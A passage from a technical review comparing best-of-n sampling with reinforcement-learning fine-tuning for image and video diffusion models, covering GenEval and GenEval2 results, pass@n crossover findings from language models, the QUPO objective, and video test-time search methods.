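The best-known case of selection matching RL on images has this weakness. *SANA 1.5* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selected from 2,048 images per prompt, drawn from a 4.8-billion-parameter diffusion model, and raised the model's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96, about what Flow-GRPO reaches with one image. The position score rose from 0.59 to 0.96, which seems to contradict Bhatnagar's result.

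The selector was a small vision-language model that Xie and colleagues trained on about 2 million images from another generator, labeled by GenEval's own software. It compares images in pairs, in a tournament, and keeps the one it rates as more likely to match the prompt. None of the training prompts came from the benchmark, but the selector had learned to predict what GenEval passes, including GenEval's mistakes, and GenEval then scored the images it selected. The 0.96 shows that the image model can produce an image that GenEval passes for nearly every prompt. It is unknown how many of those images people would accept.

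Xie and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model on 144,291 images that GenEval's software had marked as correct, which raised its overall score from 0.72 to 0.81 and its score for positions from 0.34 to 0.59. Selection accounts for only the later rise from 0.81 to 0.96.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much weaker generator, selection raised the position score from 0.04 to 0.75. Even if GenEval's errors inflate that figure, it suggests that a base model can satisfy many position prompts, but only rarely. Bhatnagar's 1,024-image test suggests the same. The two studies can both be right, because one used sixteen images and the other used two thousand.

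### Other rewards, generators and checkpoints

Best-of-n looks most attractive for rendering text. Bhatnagar gave 200 prompts for signs and labels to the base model and to a Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained on the text-recognition reward. The text was right in 32.8% of single base images and 57.5% of single fine-tuned images. The reward can also serve as the selector, because the requested text is known, and with it one fine-tuned image is worth 5.6 base images. With a perfect selector it would be worth 3.3, and with the general vision-language selector even 32 base images did not match one fine-tuned image. A single automatic judge decided which images were correct, and a hand check found that about one in five of the images it passed were wrong.

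FLUX.1-dev gave similar results to Stable Diffusion on the 398 prompts. A public checkpoint trained on the GenEval reward raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 70.3%. With a perfect selector, one fine-tuned image was worth 6.4 base-model images. With the vision-language selector, best-of-16 trailed the fine-tuned checkpoint by 8.1 points, and most of that gap again came from prompts about position. No one has checked these images by eye, and there is no gap when the vision-language judge alone scores them.

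Three more checkpoints of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show how much depends on the training run:

| Checkpoint | One image correct | Exchange rate, perfect selector | Best-of-16 minus one fine-tuned image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, main | 68.0% | 7.5 | −9.3 |
| Flow-GRPO, second run by another group | 69.6% | 8.7 | −10.9 |
| DiffusionNFT, another RL method | 63.5% | 5.2 | −4.7 |
| Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty | 58.1% | – | +0.7 |

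Best-of-16 matches the checkpoint trained without a KL penalty only on average, because that checkpoint kept most of its lead on position prompts and lost accuracy on the others. Zhang and Liu found it no worse than the main checkpoint on GenEval's own prompts (92% against 91%). The checkpoint trained without the penalty may therefore have lost accuracy mainly on prompts that differ more from its training set, or the training reward may have been too lenient to show the loss.

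All of these are public checkpoints, so Bhatnagar could not vary the length of training or change one setting at a time. A longer or better run might raise the number of base-model images that one fine-tuned image is worth, and nobody has measured how that number grows during training. The number also measures only whether an image matches its prompt. The selected images and the fine-tuned images both scored about 5.4 out of 10 on an automatic measure of attractiveness.

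### Whether training only reweighted the base model

The log-odds of success rose by 1.80 on average, which multiplies the odds by six. If the rise had been the same for every prompt, as under an ideal KL penalty, the fine-tuned model would have been correct 61.5% of the time, but it was correct 68.0% of the time. In simulations, the method of estimating the rise explained only 1.7 points of this 6.5-point gap. A uniform rise would also make one fine-tuned image worth 4.5 base-model images, but the observed figure against the same base model is 7.2.

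Sampling noise cannot explain 69% of the variation between prompts, and the gain varied with the type of prompt. Calculated from average success rates, the odds rose about 18-fold on position prompts and less than 2-fold on prompts with two counted kinds of object. This is strong evidence against a uniform shift, but weaker evidence against reweighting in general, because the theory describes prompts that the training optimises, and none of the 398 prompts was among them. How far a gain spreads to new prompts presumably depends on which prompts the model was trained on. Position prompts make up 41% of those sampled in training, according to Zhang and Liu, and none of the training prompts involve counting two kinds of object.

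Zhang and Liu avoid much of this problem by comparing prompts of the same type. They grouped GenEval's position prompts by how often the base model had solved them in 32 tries. After RL, the success rate was 93% for prompts the base model had never solved, 91% for those it had solved once or twice, and 95% for those it had solved 9 to 16 times. Training must therefore have multiplied the odds of success by roughly 200 for prompts solved once or twice and by 30 for those solved 9 to 16 times. Chance in the small counts could explain some of that difference but hardly all of it. On the other five skills, the success rate after RL did depend on the base model's, rising from 31% for prompts it had never solved to 93% for those it had solved 9 to 16 times.

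So on position prompts, training seems to have corrected something that many prompts share, even where the base model produced almost no successes to reweight. Flow-GRPO penalises whole denoising paths rather than finished pictures, which also allows unequal gains, but that alone probably would not bring every position prompt to about the same level.

Bhatnagar also measured when during sampling the change happens. On 33 prompts with a large gain from RL, one model began each picture and the other finished it. 89% of the gain remained when the fine-tuned model took only the first 8 of the 40 steps, but only 30% remained when it took only the last 32. Half of the gain was present after 3.5 steps, when the latent is still almost pure noise. Guidance, which also ties a picture to its prompt, took 10 steps to reach half of its effect.

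The early steps determine the rough layout, so this fits the large gains on positions. It also fits Bhatnagar's finding that one judge's scores for failed base images predicted no better than chance which of them would turn into images that the other judge passed. If RL mainly repaired images that were almost right, the failed images with higher scores should have turned into passes more often. The 33 prompts were chosen for their large gains, though, and training may work differently where it improves colours or counts by a few points.

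## What happens when both models may draw many images

Bhatnagar's exchange rate compares many base-model images with one fine-tuned image. But users can draw many images from the fine-tuned model too, so it also matters which model gains more from extra draws. In language models, the RL-trained model usually does better with one attempt, but the base model often catches up or overtakes it when both get many attempts.

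### The crossover in language models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models trained on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. They used RL versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 that others had released, gave each RL model and its base model the same prompts, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem on most benchmarks. They measured pass@n to find out which problems each model could solve at all.

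The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and for questions about pictures, where the model reads an image but does not draw one.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

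| GRPO training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The losses at 256 attempts are small compared with the gains at one attempt, but on new problems the last 150 training steps raised the score by 1.2 points at one attempt and lowered it by 2.7 at 256. Even in this paper, the crossover doesn't always happen. On MATH500, an easier set, models trained with six RL algorithms all solved 96.4% to 97.4% of problems at 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model's 96.2%.

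Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since a wrong derivation can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved at least once, and found a sound derivation for 24 of 25. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

A KL penalty did not prevent the crossover. With the penalty, accuracy was about the same at one attempt and much lower at 128 attempts. Making the RL model's sampling as random as the base model's did not close the gap either. Training on solutions written by a stronger model raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

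### Whether other training extends a model's reach

The main counterexample at first was ProRL, a much longer RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose developers reported that it solved new problems. Four of the developers later helped test it for *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Chance affects both counts, since either model can miss a question that it rarely gets right, but it would not produce such a large difference between them.

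The totals combine tasks with very different results. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% at 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led 28% to 4% at one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% at 1,024. ProRL kept its lead throughout on three other kinds of puzzle. Of its 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

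Two papers support the view that RL mostly makes existing successes more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after RL, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models and checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved in eight attempts. Only 3.5% of these still counted as solved only by the RL model when Yang drew more answers or read the solutions.

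On some other tasks, RL does extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications of programs. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, while the starting model solved one that the RL model did not. In a controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pretrained model practically never solved the hardest problems even in 1,024 attempts, while the RL model solved them reliably within 16. RL may have helped more on these tasks because they are probably less familiar to a pretrained model than school mathematics is.

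A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@256 falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual maths problems during training and found that some unsolvable ones became solvable, while a larger number became unsolvable. They attribute the net loss to the choice of training problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass over the training set, accuracy at one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while accuracy at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

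The same arithmetic applies to Flow-GRPO's groups of 24 images. A prompt that produces an average of one success per 24 images has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in 128.

### Why the hardest prompts decide

Suppose that a base model succeeds 5% of the time on every prompt, and that a fine-tuned model always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the rest. With one draw, the fine-tuned model wins by 50% to 5%. The base model passes it at 14 draws and reaches

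$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

at 64, while the fine-tuned model stays at 50% however many draws it gets.

If training reached the tilted distribution on every prompt, the fine-tuned model would lead at every n, because an ideal tilt raises the odds of success everywhere. A crossover therefore requires some prompts to get worse, which is possible because the same weights are used for every prompt. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves this for an idealised model that chooses among a fixed set of strategies shared by all prompts. RL shifts probability toward the strategies that succeed most often on average, so if a prompt depends on a strategy that does poorly on other prompts, its success rate falls.

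With many draws, the comparison between the models depends only on the hardest prompts. A prompt with a 5% success rate is almost certain to be solved in 128 draws, while one with a 0.1% success rate is solved 12% of the time. Liu shows that the base model must eventually overtake the RL-trained model if the hardest prompts depend only on strategies with below-average success. If a strategy that works well on average also solves the hardest prompts, the base model may never overtake it. Liu concludes that RL cannot extend what a model can solve without a tradeoff, but the theory uses a fixed set of strategies, so it does not cover a model that learns a new one.

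*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds losses on prompts that the base model solves only rarely. On these prompts, RL can make the model settle on a wrong answer and stop producing the rare right one.

### The crossover in image generators

Wang and Ying looked for the same crossover in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, drawing 128 images per prompt from the base model and from each fine-tuned version. They tested four RL methods, each trained on GenEval's rules. The test prompts came from GenEval2, a harder benchmark of 800 prompts that combine more objects, attributes, counts and relations. A vision-language model answers a question about each element of the prompt, and the image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers, so one badly wrong element pulls the whole score down. Wang and Ying used this score both to select the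 best image and to evaluate it, which makes this best-of-n with a perfect selector.

| Images per prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO, official checkpoint | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.644 |

The official Flow-GRPO checkpoint is ahead of the base model at 16 images and just behind it at 32. GRPO-Guard, a variant meant to limit over-optimisation, falls behind between 8 and 16 images. The other two methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, generate without guidance. Compared with an unguided base model, they are also ahead at one image (0.183 and 0.204 against 0.100) and behind at 128 (0.561 and 0.581 against 0.606).

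The effect depended on how many elements a prompt included. On prompts with three or four elements, RL helped a lot at one image, but the advantage mostly disappeared as n grew. On prompts with nine or ten, RL made little difference at one image, and all four methods did worse than the base model at 128 images.

BAGEL, a single model that handles text and both reads and generates images, shows the reversal too. Training it with UniGRPO, an RL method for such models, raised its score at one image. By four images the trained model scored below the base model (0.406 against 0.419), and at 64 the gap was wider (0.689 against 0.717).

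Two other tasks gave different results. For text in pictures, Wang and Ying used models trained on the text-recognition reward and asked for texts about twice as long as those in training. The fine-tuned models stayed ahead at every n, but their lead shrank as n grew. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable because both models approach the maximum score of 1. For preferences, they trained on PickScore and tested on new prompts with HPSv2, and the lead stayed about the same up to 128 images.

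The preference result is consistent with a reward that training can raise slightly in almost every picture, for instance by changing the style. Prompts that specify the number and colour of several objects are different, because the model may succeed on them only rarely, and training can eliminate those rare successes. The preference test doesn't show that people liked the selected pictures more, since HPSv2 both selected and scored them.

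### Reward quantiles

Wang and Ying describe all these results with one formula. Let $Q(u)$ be the reward at quantile $u$, so that 90% of a model's images for a prompt score no higher than $Q(0.9)$. Best-of-n selects an image whose rank has density $n u^{n-1}$, as in the earlier derivation of its KL divergence, so its expected reward is the average of $Q(u)$ with that weight. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the fine-tuned model's quantile minus the base model's, averaged over prompts, then the fine-tuned model's advantage at n images each is

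$$A_n = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

With one image, all quantiles count equally. With 128, the top 1% of images carries 72% of the weight.

In the example with success rates of 5% and 50%, the base model's reward is 0 up to the 95th percentile and 1 above it. The fine-tuned model's is 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the others, or 0.5 on average at every quantile. So $\Delta Q$ is +0.5 for the bottom 95% and −0.5 for the top 5%, and the formula gives

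$$A_n = 0.5 \times 0.95^n - 0.5 \times (1 - 0.95^n) = 0.95^n - 0.5$$

This is +0.45 for one image and −0.46 for 64, the same gaps as before.

The measured quantiles match the results on the three tasks. On GenEval2, the fine-tuned models were worse at the top quantiles. On text, they were still better there, but their advantage shrank sharply near the top. On preferences, their advantage stayed nearly constant.

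The formula is an identity that holds for any two models, so the match is expected and doesn't explain why training lowers the top quantiles. A loss of variety is a likely cause, but variety alone doesn't determine which model scores higher. Flow-GRPO cut the average perceptual difference between two images for the same prompt from 0.698 to 0.576. A model trained with Wang and Ying's own method was also less varied than the base model (0.645), yet it scored higher at 128 images.

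Stopping the training early did not help either. An earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint, with a GenEval score of 0.88, fell behind the base model at just four images. At 128 images it scored 0.632, while two Flow-GRPO checkpoints with higher GenEval scores reached 0.647 and 0.666. In the language-model run of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the score with many attempts kept falling as training continued.

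### Training for many draws

Standard RL rewards each image for its own score, which amounts to maximising best-of-1. Wang and Ying's alternative, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), maximises a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k rewards for k from 1 to some limit $T$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} k^{\alpha}\, B_k$$

Here $B_k$ is the expected best-of-k reward, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on large k. This objective gives more weight to higher reward quantiles, whereas standard RL weights all quantiles equally.

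To turn this into an update, QUPO measures how much each image in a training group adds to best-of-k. It takes the average best score over all sets of k images that include the image, and subtracts the average over all sets of k that leave it out. For the earlier group of four images with scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the results are +0.67, 0, 0 and −0.67 with k = 1, and +0.5, −0.17, −0.17 and −0.17 with k = 2. With k = 2, the update pushes the two middle images down as much as the worst one, and pushes only the best image up. The rest of the training procedure is unchanged.

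The next table gives GenEval2 scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with different values of $T$, with $\alpha = -0.5$.

| Largest k in training | 1 image | 16 images | 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no RL | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.501 | 0.673 |
| 8 | 0.222 | 0.524 | 0.697 |
| 16 | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 |
| 23 | 0.226 | 0.524 | 0.697 |

The $T = 1$ setting is close to ordinary RL and shows the usual reversal. With $T = 16$, the model leads at every n tested and reaches 0.700 at 128 images. Training on best-of-16 alone also prevents the reversal (0.695 at 128) but gains much less at one image (0.191).

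QUPO's lead over the base model still shrinks, from 0.048 at one image to 0.015 at 128. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of combined concepts, the two models are nearly equal at 128 images (0.856 and 0.854), while Flow-GRPO trails at 0.823. On BAGEL, too, QUPO and the base model are almost equal at 64 images. So the new objective mostly prevents a loss of what the base model can produce in many tries, and adds little to it. QUPO also scores lower on GenEval, the training benchmark, at 0.88 compared with 0.95 for the official Flow-GRPO checkpoint.

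### A test in which RL keeps its lead

Bhatnagar also let both models draw many images, using the same official Flow-GRPO checkpoint, and found that the base model did not overtake the RL model. With a perfect selector, the RL model's lead fell from 26.8 points at one image to 11.8 at 32. Within 128 tries, both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts and neither solved 13. Only the RL model solved 20, and only the base model solved 3. After the labellers agreed on written rules for disputed colours and counts, those last two figures were 20 and 5.

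By the first count, the RL model solved 96.0% of the prompts and the base model 91.7%, so the RL model's lead had shrunk to about four percentage points. The base model solved half of those 20 prompts within 1,024 tries, so it might overtake the RL model if both had thousands of tries, though that would matter little to anyone who pays for images.

The number of draws does not explain why the two studies disagree, because Wang and Ying saw the official checkpoint fall behind within 32 draws and Bhatnagar tested well beyond that. The base model's guidance also differed, but Bhatnagar got almost the same results with Wang and Ying's setting of 4.5 as with 7.

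Using one model as both selector and judge does not explain the result either, because both comparisons allowed a perfect selector. Wang and Ying also repeated their comparison with one vision-language model selecting images and another judging them, and Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard still fell behind.

The most likely reason is that the studies used different prompts. Bhatnagar's resemble the training prompts, and 13 of the 20 that only RL solved specify a position. Since training included many position prompts, a strategy for placing objects correctly would have earned a high average reward. Under Liu's theory, RL can then improve results on the hardest prompts and avoid a crossover. GenEval2 contains other kinds of prompts, such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits", which requires two correct counts. Selection also did better on prompts of this kind in Bhatnagar's study.

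Scoring errors may add to the difference. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of incorrect images, a prompt with 128 incorrect images will still have at least one pass 72% of the time. This may help the base model more, since its mistakes are probably more varied. In Bhatnagar's study, a person checked every prompt that the automatic judges credited to only one model. Nobody has done this for the GenEval2 images, where partial scores also count.

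Wang and Ying's results are good evidence that RL can make an image generator worse at producing rare, high-scoring images of complex scenes. The pattern holds for several RL methods, two generators and several automatic scorers, but we don't know how large the difference would look to people. Bhatnagar's results are good evidence that RL can also make correct images common where the base model almost never draws one, though they come from a close study of one checkpoint, on prompts that resemble its training set.

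RL's lead also stays much closer to its one-image size with a practical selector than with a perfect one. When the vision-language selector chose from 16 images per model, Bhatnagar's fine-tuned model was correct on 77.8% of prompts and the base model on 58.8%, a lead of 19 points.

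## What changes for video

No published study seems to have run both best-of-n and RL on the same video model, so video has no counterpart to the image experiments of Bhatnagar and of Wang and Ying. Rawal and colleagues used Wan2.1, a video model, but only to make still pictures. The evidence for video comes from separate studies of selection and of fine-tuning. Best-of-n mostly helps video generators too and usually does as well as more elaborate searches, but it is much less clear that it improves motion.

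### What one video costs

Wan2.1 is a family of open video models, with a small version of 1.3 billion parameters and a large one of 14 billion. In *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling*, He, Duan and colleagues (2026) timed the large version at 200 seconds for a two-second clip on one H100 graphics card. By their figures, that clip takes about as much computation as nine clips from the small version.

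Most video experiments draw about ten candidates. If rewards follow a bell curve, best-of-10 raises the reward by 1.54 standard deviations on average, more than half of the 2.51 gained by best-of-100. A small n does much worse on prompts that the generator rarely gets right.

The large amount of compute needed to generate video makes RL harder too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter model, to solve puzzles by generating 81-frame videos. Generating 16 videos for each of 30,000 puzzles comes to about 480,000 videos. Best-of-10 needs nine extra videos per request, so it would reach that total after about 53,000 requests. Neither total depends on how much compute each video takes, so high compute per video does not by itself favour either method.

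### Best-of-n against guided search

In *Video-T1*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 30 videos per prompt from six open models. They chose among the videos with three selectors, and with a fourth that averaged the other three's rankings. They scored the results on VBench, a benchmark covering 16 aspects of a video. Scores rose with n for every model and then levelled off, and the combined selector worked best. CogVideoX-5B's total score rose from 81.6 to 84.4, and its score on prompts with several objects rose from 62 to 84.

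Two other methods search during sampling. *Diffusion latent beam search*, from *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025), keeps several latents at each denoising step and tries several samples of fresh noise on each. It then looks ahead to estimate the finished videos and continues with the most promising candidates. *EvoSearch*, from *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025), scores a group of latents at a few denoising steps, keeps the best and makes slightly altered copies of them.

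He and colleagues compared both methods with best-of-10 at a budget of 1,000 function evaluations, enough to generate ten videos with the small Wan2.1. They selected videos with VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences about video, and evaluated the results on VBench, using 110 prompts with five seeds each. The last column shows results for their own method, which repairs weak candidates.

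| VBench total | One video | Best-of-10 | Latent beam search | EvoSearch | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 1.3B, 2 seconds | 81.9 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 83.8 |
| Wan2.1 1.3B, 5 seconds | 82.1 | 82.7 | – | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| Wan2.1 14B | 83.7 | 84.1 | – | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Wan2.1-VACE 1.3B | 81.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 80.1 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 |

(The totals in the last two rows are calculated from separate scores for quality and for match with the prompt, which VBench weights 4 to 1.)

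On the three Wan2.1 rows, best-of-10 beats the two guided searches, though EvoSearch ties it on VACE. Random search similarly beat local search on FLUX. On CogVideoX-2B, none of the three methods helps, although Liu, Wang and colleagues had raised the same model's total score from 80.9 to 83.9. They drew up to 30 videos and used different selectors, so the choice of selector may matter more than that of search.

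Guided search also takes longer than best-of-n with the same compute. *PreviewDiff* (2026) points out that a service can generate and score all the best-of-n candidates in parallel, while a guided search has to wait for scores at each round. *PhyEditBench* (2026), a benchmark for physically realistic image editing, cut EvoSearch to a single search step because the full method used too much computation.

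The repair method starts with six videos. It drops the two that match the prompt worst and adds noise back to the two with the weakest motion. A vision-language model rewrites the prompts for those two to address the fault, and the generator denoises those videos again. A second round, with less added noise, improves appearance. In a blind test of 100 comparisons, people preferred the repair method's video in 68 and the best-of-10 video in 18. However, the other methods did not have the advantage of rewritten prompts, and with a budget of four videos, plain best-of-4 did better than the repair method.

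In these results, picking the best of 10 clips from the small Wan2.1 closes 58% of the gap in VBench score between it and the large version, using about 14% more computation than one clip from the large version. The repair method closes the whole gap. Among image models, PixArt-Σ needed only random search to match FLUX, so plain selection looks weaker for video, though this is only one pair of models.

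### What selectors miss

About 85% of best-of-10's gain on the small Wan2.1 came from a better match with the prompt. VideoAlign's motion score for the selected videos rose from 0.96 to 1.12, but VBench's score for smooth motion fell slightly, from 96.7 to 96.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that smoothness and flicker improved less than most other aspects. They suggest that current generators have trouble controlling motion precisely and that flicker is hard to assess. A score near 97 also leaves little room for improvement, and a smoothness measure can give a video a lower score because it contains more movement.

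Vision-language models can miss obvious faults in a video. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Wan2.2 to solve mazes and tried Qwen2.5-VL as the reward. Qwen2.5-VL gave a visibly glitchy video full marks and reported no glitches. Before RL, 33.3% of Wan2.2's videos followed the best path exactly. RL with the Qwen2.5-VL reward lowered this to 11.1%, while RL with a rule that tracked the path raised it to 61.1%. A newer judge may do better, but best-of-n with Qwen2.5-VL would have favoured the same kind of mistake.

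Some newer rewards measure physical or geometric consistency directly, as the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes.

### Fine-tuning video models

DanceGRPO (2025) applied Flow-GRPO's group-scoring RL to video. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on it by using the evaluator's gradient to determine which parts of a video the update should affect. With DanceGRPO's sampler, the new method scored 53.5 on VBench-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 50.8 for ordinary group-scoring RL. In a blind test with another sampler, people preferred the new method's videos in 31% of comparisons and the base model's in 19%. The other half were ties, so the visible improvement was modest.

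Many developers avoid generating videos during training by learning from a fixed set of ranked pairs. The paper that introduced VideoAlign also introduced such a method, Flow-DPO. It adds noise to both videos in a pair and measures the network's prediction error on each. If $\Delta(x)$ is the current model's error on video $x$ minus the base model's, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\Delta(x_{\text{worse}})-\Delta(x_{\text{better}})\big]\right)$$

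where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the base model. The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting the preferred video relative to the rejected one.

Reward fine-tuning has similar side effects in video and images. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that VBench-2.0's diversity score fell from 58.6 to 29.5 with PickScore as the reward and to 52.4 with VideoAlign. Its own method raised the score to 64.4, so fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. In *FewStepRL* (2026), which fine-tuned a fast video generator, the group-scoring method with the largest gain in training reward also lost more on held-out measures. Training through the reward gradient ended slightly below its starting reward and needed several numerical shortcuts because the gradient has to pass through a large decoder and reward model.

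Puzzle videos give the clearest evidence about correctness, because a program can check them. Both puzzle studies first trained the model to imitate solution videos, so "before RL" below means after that training. The last column shows the smallest n at which best-of-n with a perfect selector, applied to the model before RL, could match one video from the RL model.

| Task | Correct before RL | Correct after RL | Smallest possible n |
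|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (Zhu and colleagues) | 66.1% | 72.2% | 2 |
| Connecting coloured dots (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.4% | 7.9% | 4 |
| Box-pushing (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.9% | 6.1% | 3 |
| Regular maze (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | 33.3% | 61.1% | 3 |
| Irregular maze (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | 56.9% | 47.9% | 1 |
| Maze with traps (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | 38.9% | 90.3% | 5 |
| Box-pushing (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | 4.2% | 30.6% | 9 |

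These values of n assume that all puzzles of a type are equally hard, so the true values may be much higher, as the measured rate was for Bhatnagar's images. Still, a perfect selector is realistic here, because a program given the puzzle's layout can check every candidate.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues drew up to 16 videos per maze from the RL model, and its results kept improving, though more slowly after eight. They did not sample the model before RL in the same way. Doing so would have given an exchange rate between extra samples and RL, and shown whether the two models' curves cross.

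Rare successes also limit RL. When Zhu and colleagues gave credit only for fully solved puzzles, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate on the coloured dots only from 2.4% to 2.5%. At the starting rate, at least two thirds of the groups of 16 would contain no success, so the model would learn nothing from them. Partial credit solved this. Zhu and colleagues also found that updating only the first 10 of 20 denoising steps cut the time per update from 156 to 93.5 seconds with almost no loss, which fits Bhatnagar's finding that the early steps account for most of what RL changes.

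### The nearest comparison

*VIGOR* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used one reward for both selection and fine-tuning, but on different generators. The reward checks whether a video shows a consistent three-dimensional scene. A pretrained network estimates the depth and camera position in each frame, predicts where points should appear in other frames, and compares these predictions with the positions a tracker finds.

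Selection used ten CausVid videos for each of 2,560 prompts. Fine-tuning used the best and worst of those ten to train the small Wan2.1, first by imitation of the best and then with Flow-DPO. The epipolar error in the table is a separate measure of geometric consistency, and lower is better. The movement score comes from VBench.

| Generator and method | Epipolar error | Movement score |
|---|---|---|
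| CausVid, one video | 5.55 | – |
| CausVid, best-of-10 | 3.44 | – |
| Wan2.1, one video | 2.83 | 27.3 |
| Wan2.1, imitation | 2.34 | 15.6 |
| Wan2.1, imitation and Flow-DPO | 2.13 | 25.8 |

Selection reduced the error by 38% and fine-tuning by 25%, but selection isn't necessarily the better method, because the fine-tuned model, Wan2.1, started with a much lower error and was trained on another model's videos rather than its own. Running best-of-10 on Wan2.1 with the same reward would have allowed a direct comparison.

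This reward also favours still scenes, since a scene in which nothing moves is easy to keep consistent. Imitation cut the movement score almost in half, and the team added a penalty for stillness to the Flow-DPO stage. They do not report movement scores for best-of-10, which had no such penalty and may also have picked stiller videos.

### Generators that produce frames in order

Most video diffusion models denoise all frames together. Some newer ones finish a short chunk of frames, keep it fixed and generate the next chunk from it. Beam search can then work much as it does for text, because the selector can evaluate each finished chunk before the next one begins. Generating the chunks in order makes this possible, even though they are continuous latents rather than tokens.

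Choosing at every chunk can gain more than choosing among whole videos. Suppose a video has ten chunks, its reward is the sum of ten independent chunk scores, and each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-4 on whole videos raises the expected reward by $1.03\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.3. Choosing the best of four at every chunk generates the same number of chunks and raises it by $10 \times 1.03$, or 10.3. But if the first chunk determines the whole reward, for example because it contains the wrong animal, choosing at later chunks adds nothing.

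*Stream-T1* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LongLive with 30-second videos for 128 prompts. LongLive generates each chunk in four denoising steps. The first three columns are VideoAlign scores, and the last is VBench's measure of whether the subject stays the same.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with prompt | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | −0.169 | −0.002 | 1.073 | 97.90 |
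| Best-of-n | −0.083 | 0.062 | 1.160 | 98.13 |
| Beam search | −0.077 | 0.165 | 1.159 | 98.28 |
| Stream-T1 | −0.073 | 0.226 | 1.170 | 98.43 |

Beam search improved motion 2.6 times as much as best-of-n did, while the two were nearly equal on visual quality and on how well the video matched the prompt. This is roughly what the simple case predicts if motion can go wrong in any chunk and the content is mostly settled early. But the size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison does not list the methods' budgets and VideoAlign was also among the models used for selection.

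Stream-T1 adds to beam search by starting each chunk from noise similar to the noise that produced the previous good chunk, and by using the scores to decide which earlier frames stay in the generator's memory. Without selection, these additions left motion quality at 0.014, almost the same as for a single video.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used a tree search that generates several first frames, checks their objects and colours, and drops weak branches as the video continues. On three generators that produce frames in order, it reached about the same VBench scores as best-of-n with 31% to 35% of the computation.

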